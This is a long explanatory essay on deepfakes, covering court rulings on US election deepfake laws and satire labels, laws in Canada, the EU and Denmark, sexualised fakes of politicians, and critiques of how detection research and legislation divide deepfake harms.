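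The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) records that users reposted the video more than 240,000 times and cites evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting senator thought it realistic. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly denounced it. In September he signed two laws against election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

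Both fakes cloned the voice of a national politician in an election year. But the phone call contained no hint of a joke and gave voters a false reason not to vote. The video had Harris insult herself in a way no candidate would, and Kohls had labelled it a parody. Musk's post left out the label, so people who saw only his post had to recognise the parody from its absurdity.

### Four ways to draw the line

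One could classify a fake by its maker's intent, what a reasonable viewer would believe, whether it carries a label, or its effect on voting. Each method misclassifies some fakes.

Requiring proof of intent to deceive protects satirists who mislead people by accident. Rothman suggests that some American legislatures include this requirement because they worry that punishing carelessness would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Requiring only intent to influence an election wouldn't protect satirists, because they often have that intent too. For example, Dawn O'Brien, who sued with The Babylon Bee over Hawaii's election law, wanted to post AI pictures that might persuade people to vote against the governor.

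A test based on the maker's intent classifies the Harris video as satire however many people the reposts mislead, because Kohls's intentions did not change when Musk shared it. A court could instead look at the intent of each person who shares a clip, but someone who believes a fake and passes it on does not intend to deceive anyone. Intent is therefore a better guide to whom to punish than to which clips need correcting. It is also hard to prove, since a liar can always claim to have been joking.

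A test based on the reasonable viewer avoids arguments about motive, but people need background knowledge to get a joke. One of O'Brien's planned pictures showed Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green. Anyone who knows that Green is a Democrat would probably see the joke, while someone who had just moved to Hawaii might take it for news. A court would have to decide which is the reasonable viewer. If it chose the newcomer, it would treat a joke as a deception because part of the audience lacked the background. The test also penalises skill, since the better a satirist imitates a politician, the more likely viewers are to believe the imitation.

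Labels are much easier to check, but a test based on them can misclassify posts. O'Brien also wanted to post AI pictures of Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". The picture was unlabelled, so it would count as deception under this test, although hardly anyone would think Green had posed with the sign. A malicious smear would count as satire if its maker labelled it "parody". Labels can also get lost, as happened when Musk shared the Harris video.

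The effect on voting doesn't reliably separate satire from deception, though it seems closest to what election law is meant to protect. Satire that changes votes may be no worse than a persuasive newspaper column, and a phone call can be deceptive even if everyone ignores it. Effects are also hard to predict. John Mendez, the judge in *Kohls v. Bonta*, gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and put off other voters, so whether it helps or harms the campaign depends on who watches it.

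The effect test works better if it covers only false information about when, where or how to vote. The Biden call would probably count as deceptive because it implied that people who voted in the primary would give something up in November, whereas the Harris video gave no voting instructions. Even the narrower test could catch some satire, since a prosecutor could take literally the old joke that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday.

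All four tests are more accurate when applied to individual posts rather than to the video file. The Harris video was plainly satire on Kohls's own channel, but a stranger who presented the same file as a leaked recording would be deceiving people. Judging each post separately takes more work, and a platform with millions of reposts could not do it by hand, but a single judgment of the file is bound to be wrong about some of them.

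### Why California's laws fell

AB 2839, one of the two California laws, applied to people who distributed election deepfakes. It covered realistic fakes of a candidate or elected official that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Its restrictions could begin 120 days before an election and last until 60 days after it. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice in letters so large that the notice would have filled the screen on many videos.

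Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. In August 2025 he ruled for Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The law restricted political speech according to its subject and viewpoint. For example, it penalised fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one.
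2. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
3. California did have a compelling interest in honest elections. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten it, and cited the Biden call as an example.
4. The means were not the least restrictive. Laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already help people whose reputations suffer. The state could also have limited the law to falsehoods about voting procedures, let only the injured candidates sue, or relied on fact-checking.
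5. The law was also too vague. When Mendez asked whether it covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position.

California had argued that the law did not apply to the plaintiffs' work because parody does not pretend to be authentic. Mendez disagreed because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The state had also said earlier in the case that a voter could have taken the Harris video for a real recording, which undermined its argument.

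The state's lawyers then proposed dropping the letter-size rule and keeping the rest of the labelling requirement. Mendez replied that if only this requirement survived, satirists would have to label their work while people who meant to deceive would not.

The fourth step is the most debatable. California's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections, and the chatbot Grok could counter them at scale. These tools may work for a clip on X, but they can't attach a correction to a phone call, so the argument is stronger for the parody than for the robocall Mendez cited to show why the state had an interest at all.

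The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. Mendez struck it down earlier the same month for an unrelated reason, holding that a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, overrode it entirely. Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

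California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the appeal concerns AB 2655, so the outcome may not settle whether a state can require labels on satire. Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only the three plaintiffs, so in principle California could enforce the law against someone else, though a judge would probably follow the same reasoning.

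### Minnesota and later rulings

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's version of the Harris video.

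In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. His videos "are not deep fakes under the statute", because the parody label tells viewers that the statements are not factual. Franson had standing because she had added no label, so a reasonable person might have believed her post. But the court refused her request to suspend the law, because she had waited more than 16 months to make it. She had also voted for the law. The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

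The law therefore did not cover the Harris video on Kohls's channel but arguably did on Franson's account. That distinction seems right, since Franson's followers had less reason to know the video was a joke. The penalties are still severe for someone who may simply have assumed that her followers would understand. A state or local candidate who breaks the law has to give up their nomination or office.

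The Liberty Justice Center, a campaigning legal group, asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had ignored the law's plain text and left satirists unsure what they may do. The statute's definition of a deepfake does not mention labels, so satirists have to rely on the court's reading of it. Kohls and Franson's lawyers had also argued that asking whether a video is "realistic" to a "reasonable person" invites selective prosecution, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*.

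X is challenging the same law. A judge dismissed its claim that Section 230 overrides the law but left its free-speech claim open, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In December 2025 she refused to rule for X early in the case because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X amended its complaint, and the state has asked her to dismiss that version too.

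Courts in other states have ruled against deepfake election laws. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which covered election advertisements that would make a reasonable viewer believe an invented event was real. The act had no exemption for unlabelled satire. A video needed a notice on screen from beginning to end, in letters as large as any other text, and an edited clip also had to cite its original source. According to The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, the maximum penalty for a first offence was a $1,000 fine and 30 days in prison. In September a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

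Rules limited to voting procedures, which Mendez had suggested as an alternative, are not entirely safe from legal challenge either. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted one organisation, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, from Minnesota's separate law against false information about voting before the midterm elections, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The group's director had often written about whether people convicted of serious crimes may vote, a question about voting rules that, unlike the date of an election, can be legally disputed.

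Powers Gardner and Cleland contrast these laws with the narrower Texas statute of 2019, which requires intent to deceive and remains in force. They think narrow laws like this are more likely to survive, though they acknowledge that nobody has challenged the Texas statute as thoroughly as Kohls challenged California's. A Texas appeals court struck down a broader neighboring provision.

### Exemptions for satire

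Canada protects satire without requiring a label. Its Strong and Free Elections Act, which became law in June 2026, makes it illegal to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, an imitation that people are likely to mistake for a candidate, party leader or other electoral figure. Parody and satire are a defence, as Riehl (2026) explains in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*. The previous law covered people who claimed to be a candidate, but not people who manipulated a recording of one.

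The defence will require some difficult judgements. As an example of disinformation, Riehl describes a fake in which Prime Minister Mark Carney seems to call for a ban on cars. If someone made a similar video during a campaign and called it satire, a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

The European Union's AI Act relaxes its disclosure requirement for satire. Under Article 50, professional users who make an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work need only disclose the AI content in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A short note beside the video might be enough. However, whether a work is "evidently" satirical again depends on what a reasonable viewer would recognize. Deadpan satire may not meet that test and could need the full label, even though a full label is most likely to spoil this kind of satire.

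| Law | Treatment of satire | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Strong and Free Elections Act | A defence, with no label required | Law since June 2026 |
| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | Unobtrusive disclosure if evidently satirical | In effect since August 2026 |
| California, AB 2839 | Exempt only with a large label | Held unconstitutional in 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | No special treatment: exempt only with a large label | Held unconstitutional in 2026 |
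| Minnesota, deepfake law | Labelled parody falls outside the definition, on the Eighth Circuit's reading | In force, under challenge |
| Texas, 2019 law | Outside the definition unless the maker intends to deceive | In force |

Satirists whose work people might believe are safer under the Canadian and Texan laws. But these laws do nothing about a joke made in good faith that misleads thousands of voters, so a journalist or platform would have to correct it.

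### Whether a label spoils the joke

Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and Park repeated the phrase in the Hawaiian case. A deadpan parody often works by letting the audience take it seriously for a moment before they notice that something is wrong. Opening with a notice that none of it happened removes that moment. The requirement also makes satirists put the government's message in their own work, which American courts dislike even when the message is true.

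The main reply is that an unlabelled fake can spread as fact. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* (Pawelec, 2022) cites an experiment in which fewer than 15% of participants doubted that a deepfake video of a politician was authentic. That video was not satire, and the participants may have been less wary than people are now, but the experiment shows that viewers cannot be relied on to spot a good fake unaided. A satirist knows that regular followers will get the joke, but not who will see the fake after it has been reposted 240,000 times.

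Kohls's video complicates both arguments. He labelled it voluntarily and it still became very popular, so a label does not always ruin a joke. But he chose a short label that suited the video, while California would have required one that covered the screen. People who saw the video through Musk also missed the label, which suggests that a notice outside the picture is not enough. A small mark inside the picture would survive more reposts, although someone could crop it out.

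Compulsory labels mostly burden people who are willing to obey them. It might be better to penalise those who knowingly remove the label from a parody and present it as genuine. Such a rule would leave satirists alone, but it would not cover people who share a clip carelessly or parodies that never had a label.

### What political deepfakes have done to elections

In its 2024 survey of global risks, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the greatest risk of the next two years. Elections followed in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of these elections.

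The lack of detected effects on elections is weaker evidence than it sounds. Voters see a fake amid thousands of other messages, and researchers seldom have a similar group of voters who did not see it for comparison. They probably could not detect a deepfake that shifted half a percent of the vote, though a shift that small can decide a close election. A shift of five or ten points would be much harder to miss, so the evidence does count against the most alarming predictions.

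Raza also limits the claim to video, and thinks that where political fakes have plausibly affected a result, they have been audio. The most plausible case is the fake recording of Michal Šimečka before Slovakia's 2023 election. His party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with about 18% of the vote to the winner's 23%. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to move about one voter in 40 directly from Šimečka's party to the winner, or lose his party about one voter in 20 in other ways. Either is possible, since the clip appeared when the media could not easily respond. But nobody has shown that either happened, and other events in the campaign could explain the result just as well.

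Deepfakes could damage democracy without changing an election result. Pawelec regards fears of election manipulation as mostly speculative, but argues that the fear alone can undermine trust in elections. Deepfakes also let a politician caught in a genuine recording dismiss it as fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend." This would harm viewers even if every actual deepfake were harmless satire.

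The American midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections in which nearly everyone could make a convincing fake cheaply. Most of the available evidence comes from before the vote. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report by the Los Angeles County registrar that people used AI during California's June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry less about fake advertisements than about fake evidence of this kind. The OECD's incident monitor also recorded several misleading campaign advertisements, but its entries do not show whether they changed anyone's vote. Measuring this requires surveys and turnout records, which take longer than a month to collect and analyse.

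Altered footage of ballot counting is easier to tell from satire than a fake speech, because it rarely contains a joke. But many election laws would not cover it. The Texas definition requires a real person to appear to do something that never happened, so a video in which only the ballots were changed might not qualify. California's law did cover fakes of ballots and voting machines, but a court struck it down along with the rules that restricted parody.

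### Sexualised fakes of politicians

People who make sexual deepfakes of politicians sometimes call them satire. Sexual mockery of the powerful is an old form of political humour, and the fake video of Trump licking Musk's feet is an example. The video made a recognisable point about who was in charge and contained no nudity.

A realistic fake nude of a woman in parliament can do political harm without deceiving any voter. Pawelec classifies pornographic deepfakes as hate speech and argues that they discourage women from taking part in public life. On this view, they threaten "empowered inclusion", the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should be able to help make it. The harm comes from humiliation, just as a fake nude of a student may humiliate her into staying away from school.

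This is a good reason to treat realistic sexual images of politicians as harassment, whatever their makers call them. The four tests for deception don't cover what is wrong with these images, and a satirist can nearly always make a point about a minister without a realistic picture of her naked. Suggestive jokes that show no nudity or sexual activity should still count as satire, even when they are cruel.

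Even if a fake nude of a candidate is called harassment, a defendant could try to argue that it is a matter of public concern, which the American TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes for images of adults. Bans on the tools have also been challenged. In October 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes after xAI challenged it as unconstitutional, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

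## Whether grouping the harms distorts research and law

No countermeasure is strong against more than one family of deepfake harm. Researchers and legislators who treat deepfakes as a single problem may therefore put most of their effort into one harm and neglect the rest. Some critics think this has already happened. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The word "deepfake" covers several harms, and the most striking of them, the faked politician, gets most of the attention.
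2. Researchers and lawmakers follow that attention.
3. The harms need different responses, so work on one does little about the others.
4. Much of the effort spent on deepfakes is therefore misplaced.

The claim that different harms need different responses has the best support. Hash matching can help block copies of a fake nude, but it doesn't stop phone scams. Those call for other checks, such as ringing a relative back, which are no help against a fake nude. Safeguards inside image generators and voice-cloning products are the main exception, since they can obstruct several harms. The rest of the argument depends on what researchers and lawmakers have done, and the two groups have acted quite differently.

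### What detection researchers study

Raza, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, counted papers on detecting deepfakes. A search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, returned 13,159 records for 40 keyword queries. Raza discarded papers whose titles and abstracts did not mention synthetic media, papers from predatory journals and older papers with few citations. These and some smaller filters left 3,124 papers. Raza then kept only papers from major venues in fields such as computer vision and signal processing, plus preprints with at least five citations, which left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025.

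A program scored each paper's title and abstract for keywords and assigned the paper to the highest-scoring category. Forty-nine papers, including surveys and work on watermarks, addressed no particular threat. The table shows the other 389, along with Raza's classification of 13 widely cited benchmarks, which are standard collections of real and fake material that researchers use to test and compare detectors.

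| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged faces, which Raza calls public-figure video | 276 | 71.0% | 10 |
| Synthetic or cloned speech | 111 | 28.5% | 3 |
| Intimate imagery of private people | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Fakes that spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The one paper on intimate imagery appeared in 2025. Almost all of the 111 papers on speech test detectors on recordings made beforehand, so their number is weak evidence of interest in voice-clone scams. None of the 438 papers was mainly about warning someone during a live call.

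Qiwei and colleagues looked at fewer papers but read them. They searched Google Scholar for work from 2020 to 2025 that combined a word such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark" with one such as "deepfake" or "diffusion". Of the 965 results, they kept 379: papers from six leading conferences, preprints, and papers from other venues with more than 80 citations. They then discarded 61 of the 100 most cited, nearly all because the researchers had used diffusion models for something unrelated, such as finding tumours or cracks in steel.

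Of the remaining 39 papers, 34 never mentioned intimate imagery. The other five mentioned it in passing, for example in an introduction or a statement about the work's wider effects, but proposed general methods rather than defences designed against it.

### Weaknesses in the counts

Raza looked over the papers that matched no keywords but did not check a sample of the rest by hand. Raza defends this by noting that the program gave every tie to the rarer category, so borderline papers count against the thesis. Raza also estimates that if every low-confidence classification were wrong, the share of papers on public figures would fall to roughly half. The reported figures suggest a smaller drop, since removing all of the about 34 low-confidence papers from the largest category would leave 242 of 389, or 62%. But "confidence" here only measures how clearly the keywords favoured one category,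 so high-confidence classifications can also be wrong.

A bigger problem is that Raza treats papers that rely on the standard face benchmarks as typical of the largest category, research on public figures, even though most of those benchmarks are not collections of public figures. Of the ten benchmarks Raza lists, two show public figures or celebrities and three show actors, some of whom were paid to take part. Raza describes the other five only by technique or setting, such as pictures with several faces.

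The 71% therefore mostly measures research on forged faces. Training a detector on paid actors doesn't make it specific to politicians rather than classmates, although Raza found no paper that trained a detector on these benchmarks and then tested it on intimate images. So the count is poor evidence that researchers were preparing for deepfakes of politicians, though it is still good evidence that they neglected fake nudes.

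Qiwei and colleagues' sample is small, and their search terms partly determined the result. They conclude that the field has settled on tools for telling synthetic from authentic media. But a search for "detection", "forensics" and "watermark" mostly finds such tools, and tends to miss research on how to stop an image generator from undressing someone. Choosing the most cited papers also favours popular topics, so a useful paper on a neglected one could be left out. Even if the 39 papers were a random sample, finding none on intimate imagery would be compatible with up to about 7% of the field's papers addressing it.

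Both counts also underrepresent conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where Raza thinks work on victims is more likely to appear. Raza tried to extend the count to those conferences but found too few matching papers to support any figures.

Still, the two studies have mostly different faults. One used a crude method on hundreds of papers, while the other involved careful reading of a few dozen, and both found almost nothing on intimate imagery. That agreement makes it unlikely that both missed a substantial body of such work by mainstream machine-learning researchers.

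### Comparing research with harm

To show that research is out of proportion, Raza compares the number of papers to the evidence of harm. For intimate images that people make of their peers, the main evidence is the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated child abuse videos. This count is a poor substitute because the maker of such a video may be an adult stranger and the child may not exist. The South Korean school cases are much closer to what Raza wants to measure, but they come from one country.

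Raza also compares growth rates. Papers on forged faces increased about 30-fold from 2017–18 to 2025, while the foundation's count of abuse videos increased about 260-fold in a single year. The comparison means little because the video count started very low and no research field could or should grow that fast.

The most serious weakness is that Raza judges the harms by different standards. Raza counts scams when victims complain to the FBI and abuse images when analysts find them, but dismisses political deepfakes because no video is known to have decided a national election. A scam does not have to change a country's crime rate to count as harm. If every family of harms is measured by recorded incidents, political deception ranks second, behind fraud and ahead of sexual abuse, in the AI Incident Database's recent figures, although a deliberate search for cases in Kosovo raised the political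 total.

Qiwei and colleagues make a different mistake when they write that synthetic intimate imagery probably accounts for more than half of all use of generative AI. They base this partly on Bouchaud's study of Grok, which covered one chatbot for about a week and counted minimal clothing rather than lack of consent. Most people who use generative AI don't use Grok to make images.

These corrections weaken the claim that political deepfakes did little harm and make the size of the mismatch uncertain, but the mismatch remains. Even if intimate imagery accounted for only a tenth of deepfake harm, one paper in 389 would be a very small share.

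### Whether the shared name is to blame

Even if researchers have neglected intimate imagery, the name it shares with political fakes may not be the cause. Raza gives three reasons for the neglect, and only one concerns attention.

Benchmarks are the first obstacle for anyone who wants to change topic. A graduate student with a new detector for forged faces can test it on a standard collection, compare the score with dozens of earlier ones and expect reviewers to understand the result. A student who works on scam calls has to assemble the recordings, justify the test and find something to compare the result with. Working on faces is therefore safer for a career, whether or not forged faces are the most harmful fakes.

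Researchers also have trouble getting data on the harms they neglect. They can't share nude images of people who never agreed to it, and the law forbids them to collect child abuse images at all. Phone companies and the police hold most recordings of scam calls. Giving each kind of deepfake its own name would not make this data easier to get.

The remaining reason is publicity. According to Raza, one manipulated video of a head of state leads to international news coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals, while fake nudes and scams mostly appear as totals in annual reports. This is plausible, but Raza does not measure coverage or funding. The fake nudes of Taylor Swift and the Grok episode are obvious exceptions, since both were international news.

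Research on cloned speech offers a rough test of whether a separate name helps. Researchers in this field have long called it "anti-spoofing" and have their own benchmarks, named ASVspoof after the automatic speaker verification systems that the fakes are meant to fool. Raza complains that researchers trained in either tradition seldom test their detectors on the other's material. Even with a separate name, speech researchers concentrated on fakes that fool machines rather than on phone scams that fool grandparents.

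The shared name may still mislead readers by making work on one harm look like work on all of them. The five papers that mentioned sexual imagery and then proposed a general method may be an example. A reader might take them as progress against fake nudes, though nobody designed those methods for that problem.

Qiwei and colleagues consider the objection that it is unrealistic to expect computer scientists to study intimate imagery, because reviewers are uncomfortable with sexual topics and institutions offer little support. They reply that algorithmic fairness, the study of whether software treats groups equally, was a fringe topic a decade ago. A few influential papers and two dedicated conferences, both founded in 2018, helped change that. The example suggests that a neglected topic can benefit from having its own name and conferences, though fairness researchers did not have to work with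 data as sensitive as intimate images.

### Whether the effort is misplaced

Research effort is misplaced only if it would do more good elsewhere. Raza claims that extra work on live calls, intimate images or messaging apps would reduce harm more than the same amount of work on forged faces, but doesn't estimate how much harm either would prevent. Detectors help fact-checkers with political clips, but they are less useful to people who see a fake nude, who often already know it is fake. So political video may not be a bad choice if the only question is which fakes detectors should target.

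Raza could reply that detectors do badly on phone calls because hardly anyone has tried to build good ones. This reply is fair, since a much lower false-alarm rate would make them more useful. It is less convincing for intimate imagery, where accuracy is not the main obstacle. Raza does argue that detection should be part of a system that helps victims find and report images, not just a way to judge whether a picture is real.

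Qiwei and colleagues want a larger change. They think the aim should be to stop software from reproducing a particular person's likeness, and that researchers should measure whether abuse falls instead of how accurately a program detects fakes. They suggest learning from computer-security research on intimate partner violence, which assumes the attacker knows the victim personally. The makers of many fake nudes also know their victims, and may have only a few photographs to work from.

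They also think that tools built to counter deception can make sexual abuse worse. If a platform responds to synthetic media mainly by labeling it, someone can post a fake nude, label it as AI-generated, and comply with the policy while the image stays up. They give no example of a platform that has protected an abuser in this way, and Meta's Oversight Board rejected labels as a remedy for such images. The risk is mainly on platforms that apply one policy to all synthetic media.

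Qiwei and colleagues argue that computer scientists should not leave abuse to the law, because legislation takes years while the tools change within weeks. By the time Britain passed its Online Safety Act, for example, the main way of making fake nudes had moved from face swaps to diffusion models. They add that computer scientists share responsibility for the results because they developed the techniques and published them at leading conferences. These are good reasons for researchers to try to build defences, but they do not show that the defences would work.

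### Deterrence and threats still to come

Another defence of existing research is that political deepfakes did little damage in 2024 because researchers had prepared for them. Raza replies that ordinary users, journalists and investigators identified the best-known fakes, and that platforms' transparency reports for that year do not show detectors being used widely enough to have protected several national elections. Both are strong points against the idea that detectors stopped a wave of fakes.

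Raza also demands a record of fakes that somebody made and a detector suppressed. Such a record would show interception but not deterrence, because a campaign that dropped a plan to fake its opponent for fear of exposure would leave no file. Still, anyone who credits detectors with that deterrence would have to show that the campaign feared them more than it feared reporters or prosecutors, and nobody has.

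Raza takes more seriously the objection that the catastrophe may still come, and accepts that the 2024 elections are weak evidence about those of 2028. Raza replies that a possible future harm does not justify neglecting a present one, and that precaution cannot justify the current balance of research.

This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't settle how much precaution is enough, since even a small chance of a stolen election could justify a good deal of spending. A better reply is that a future threat may not look like the one researchers have studied. Election officials in 2026 were worried about altered footage of ballot counting, and a program that detects forged faces will not detect a altered ballot box. Concern about future elections could therefore also be a reason to shift some of the effort away from faces.

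### How legislatures have divided the problem

By 2026, 48 American states had addressed sexual deepfakes in law and 31 had addressed election deepfakes, so lawmakers did not follow the same pattern as detection researchers. If the shared name had drawn lawmakers towards faked politicians at the expense of other victims, more states would probably have addressed election deepfakes than sexual ones.

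States have also mostly passed separate laws for separate problems, and they have done so quickly. Rothman cites a count of 122 new deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025, along with 344 proposals. Some of the laws protect singers from imitation, others regulate actors' contracts, and one in New York requires advertisers to disclose when they use a synthetic performer.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, began with a broad category. In 2024 its study committee considered both election and sexual deepfakes, and used "deepfakes" as shorthand for all video, photographic and audio forgeries. By that December, its drafting committee had limited its work to nonconsensual pornography. Rothman reports this change but doesn't explain it. Sexual deepfakes may have been the easier subject, since restrictions on election deepfakes raise harder questions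 about free speech.

The Commission is still considering a broad category in a separate study of rights over people's names, images and likenesses. Rothman, the study's reporter, is the expert who leads its drafting. The project could eventually cover many deepfakes that are neither sexual nor political.

These counts of laws don't rule out distortion, because legislators can write a separate law for each harm and still copy unsuitable requirements from one to another. The best example is Texas, where, according to Rothman, the "intent to deceive" requirement in the election law also appeared by 2024 in the law on sexually explicit deepfakes. The requirement makes sense for elections, where it protects satirists. But a student who shares a fake nude of a classmate and tells everyone it is fake has no intent to deceive, and could use that as a defence.

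California's civil law on sexual deepfakes avoids this mistake by covering a realistic intimate image even if nobody takes it for a real event. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act falls in between, since it requires no intent to deceive but does require that the image could pass as authentic. A concern with deception may have influenced that condition too, although Congress could also have meant it to exclude cartoons and crude drawings.

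The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a milder example. It applied one labelling duty to every kind of deepfake, which does little to help the person shown in a fake nude. Lawmakers added the ban on tools for making intimate material only in 2026, after the Grok episode. The general category did not prevent them from adding a specific rule, but for two years the Act's main measure against deepfakes addressed deception much better than humiliation.

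### What happened to fraud

This account largely omits fraud, even though fraud has the largest recorded financial losses of any deepfake harm. There is no count of state laws on deepfake fraud to compare with the 48 and the 31. Rothman's survey of American law covers it only briefly, noting that existing fraud, false advertising and consumer protection laws can apply.

Legislatures may have been right to concentrate deepfake laws where older laws fell short. Someone who takes a grandmother's savings by pretending to be her grandson commits fraud whether he clones the grandson's voice or imitates it himself, so a new offence adds little. Fake nudes left a clearer gap, because a law about genuine intimate photographs may not cover an image of something that never happened.

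A few states have made fraud part of a broader offence. Since January 2025 it has been a felony in New Hampshire to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake in order to cause someone financial or reputational harm. Pennsylvania's forgery law treats a fake as a more serious crime when it is part of a scheme to defraud. Such laws give prosecutors another charge and perhaps a longer sentence, but they do not help with the usually harder problems of finding a criminal who called from abroad and getting the money back.

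The number of deepfake statutes is a bad measure of how seriously lawmakers take fraud, because a legislature can strengthen the rules for banks and phone companies without using the word "deepfake". Those rules would be a better measure. The lack of research on live deepfake calls is harder to excuse, because no older work already solves that problem.

### Denmark's bill and the case for grouping

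The strongest reason to group deepfakes in law is that separate laws leave gaps. A faked recording of a school principal ranting about pupils is neither sexual nor about an election. If a state has deepfake laws only for those two subjects, neither covers the recording, though the principal could sue for defamation. Pennsylvania's and New Hampshire's general deepfake offences could cover it if its maker meant to injure the principal.

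Denmark has gone further in this direction than most countries. In October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed a bill against sharing lifelike digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. According to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), the bill would protect the general public as well as artists and would not be limited to one kind of content. An earlier draft, outlined in the culture ministry's consultation letter *Høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (Kulturministeriet, 2025), included one protection for everyone and a separate one for performers.

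The bill is mainly a way to get imitations taken down. People in the European Union can already report illegal content to a platform under the Digital Services Act, but they have to explain why it is illegal, which is difficult if no law forbids the imitation. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the earlier draft would supply the missing legal basis. A person could then report a fake endorsement, a fake rant or a fake nude on the same ground, without proving that it was sexual, defamatory or convincing to voters.

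Stampe gave both kinds of reason for the bill. She said that deepfakes spread misinformation and create doubt about what is real. She also described how somebody had turned her profile photograph into a video of her speaking. She found this intrusive even though the video carried a satire label, so this complaint was about the use of her likeness and not about deception.

The bill exempts satire, parody and criticism of people in power, and leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. A Danish court could therefore have to decide both whether a video is a joke and how dangerous it would be if people believed it. Much will depend on those judgements, since even the video in Stampe's own case might well be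 lawful satire under her bill.

The bill is broad, but it does not group all deepfake harms because it protects only the person imitated. A grandmother who loses money to a clone of her grandson's voice is not the person imitated, and a call to her alone may not count as sharing. The bill also does not cover a fake explosion or an invented lover, since neither imitates a real person. Denmark has in effect grouped most harms to the people imitated and left people who see or hear deepfakes to rely mainly on other laws.

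Critics have also questioned the government's plan to put the new right in the Copyright Act, which the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz considers the wrong legal framework. A question to the minister recorded by Kulturudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee, concerned the apparent paradox that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while this law is meant to stop people sharing. The choice could matter in practice because, if control over a likeness works like copyright, people may be able to sign it away, which is the danger Rothman sees in American proposals.

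### Coalitions and conflicting laws

Broad laws may also attract more supporters. Musicians, actors, politicians and parents of bullied children all have reasons to support a general right over one's likeness, but a law about singers' voices would interest few of them besides the musicians. In Denmark, nine parties agreed in June 2025 to legislate. Rothman thought the NO FAKES Act had the most support of the deepfake bills then before the U.S. Congress.

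But a wide coalition does not guarantee a quick result. Denmark's earlier draft was due to take effect in July 2026. The government sent it to the European Commission for review, and the Commission commented in February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). When Stampe presented the bill in October, Parliament still had to approve it, and she hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). In the United States, Congress passed the narrow TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, while the much broader NO FAKES Act is still a bill.

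Allies also bring their own interests. NO FAKES stands for "Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe", and Rothman thinks the entertainment industry's concerns shaped the text. In her view, the 2025 version did nothing about fakes that deceive the public and could encourage more of them by creating a market in licensed replicas. It also let representatives license a person's replica without asking that person about each use. A law prompted by concern for victims could therefore mainly help companies trade in likenesses.

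Rothman nevertheless opposes dividing the law by context, with separate statutes for elections, pornography and performers. Such laws overlap and sometimes conflict, producing what she calls an "identity thicket". If somebody made a fake sexual video of a singer running for office, the singer might have claims under laws on intimate images, elections and publicity rights. Each law has its own definition and exceptions, and the laws differ from state to state. Unlike a large record company, most victims can't afford lawyers to work through these differences.

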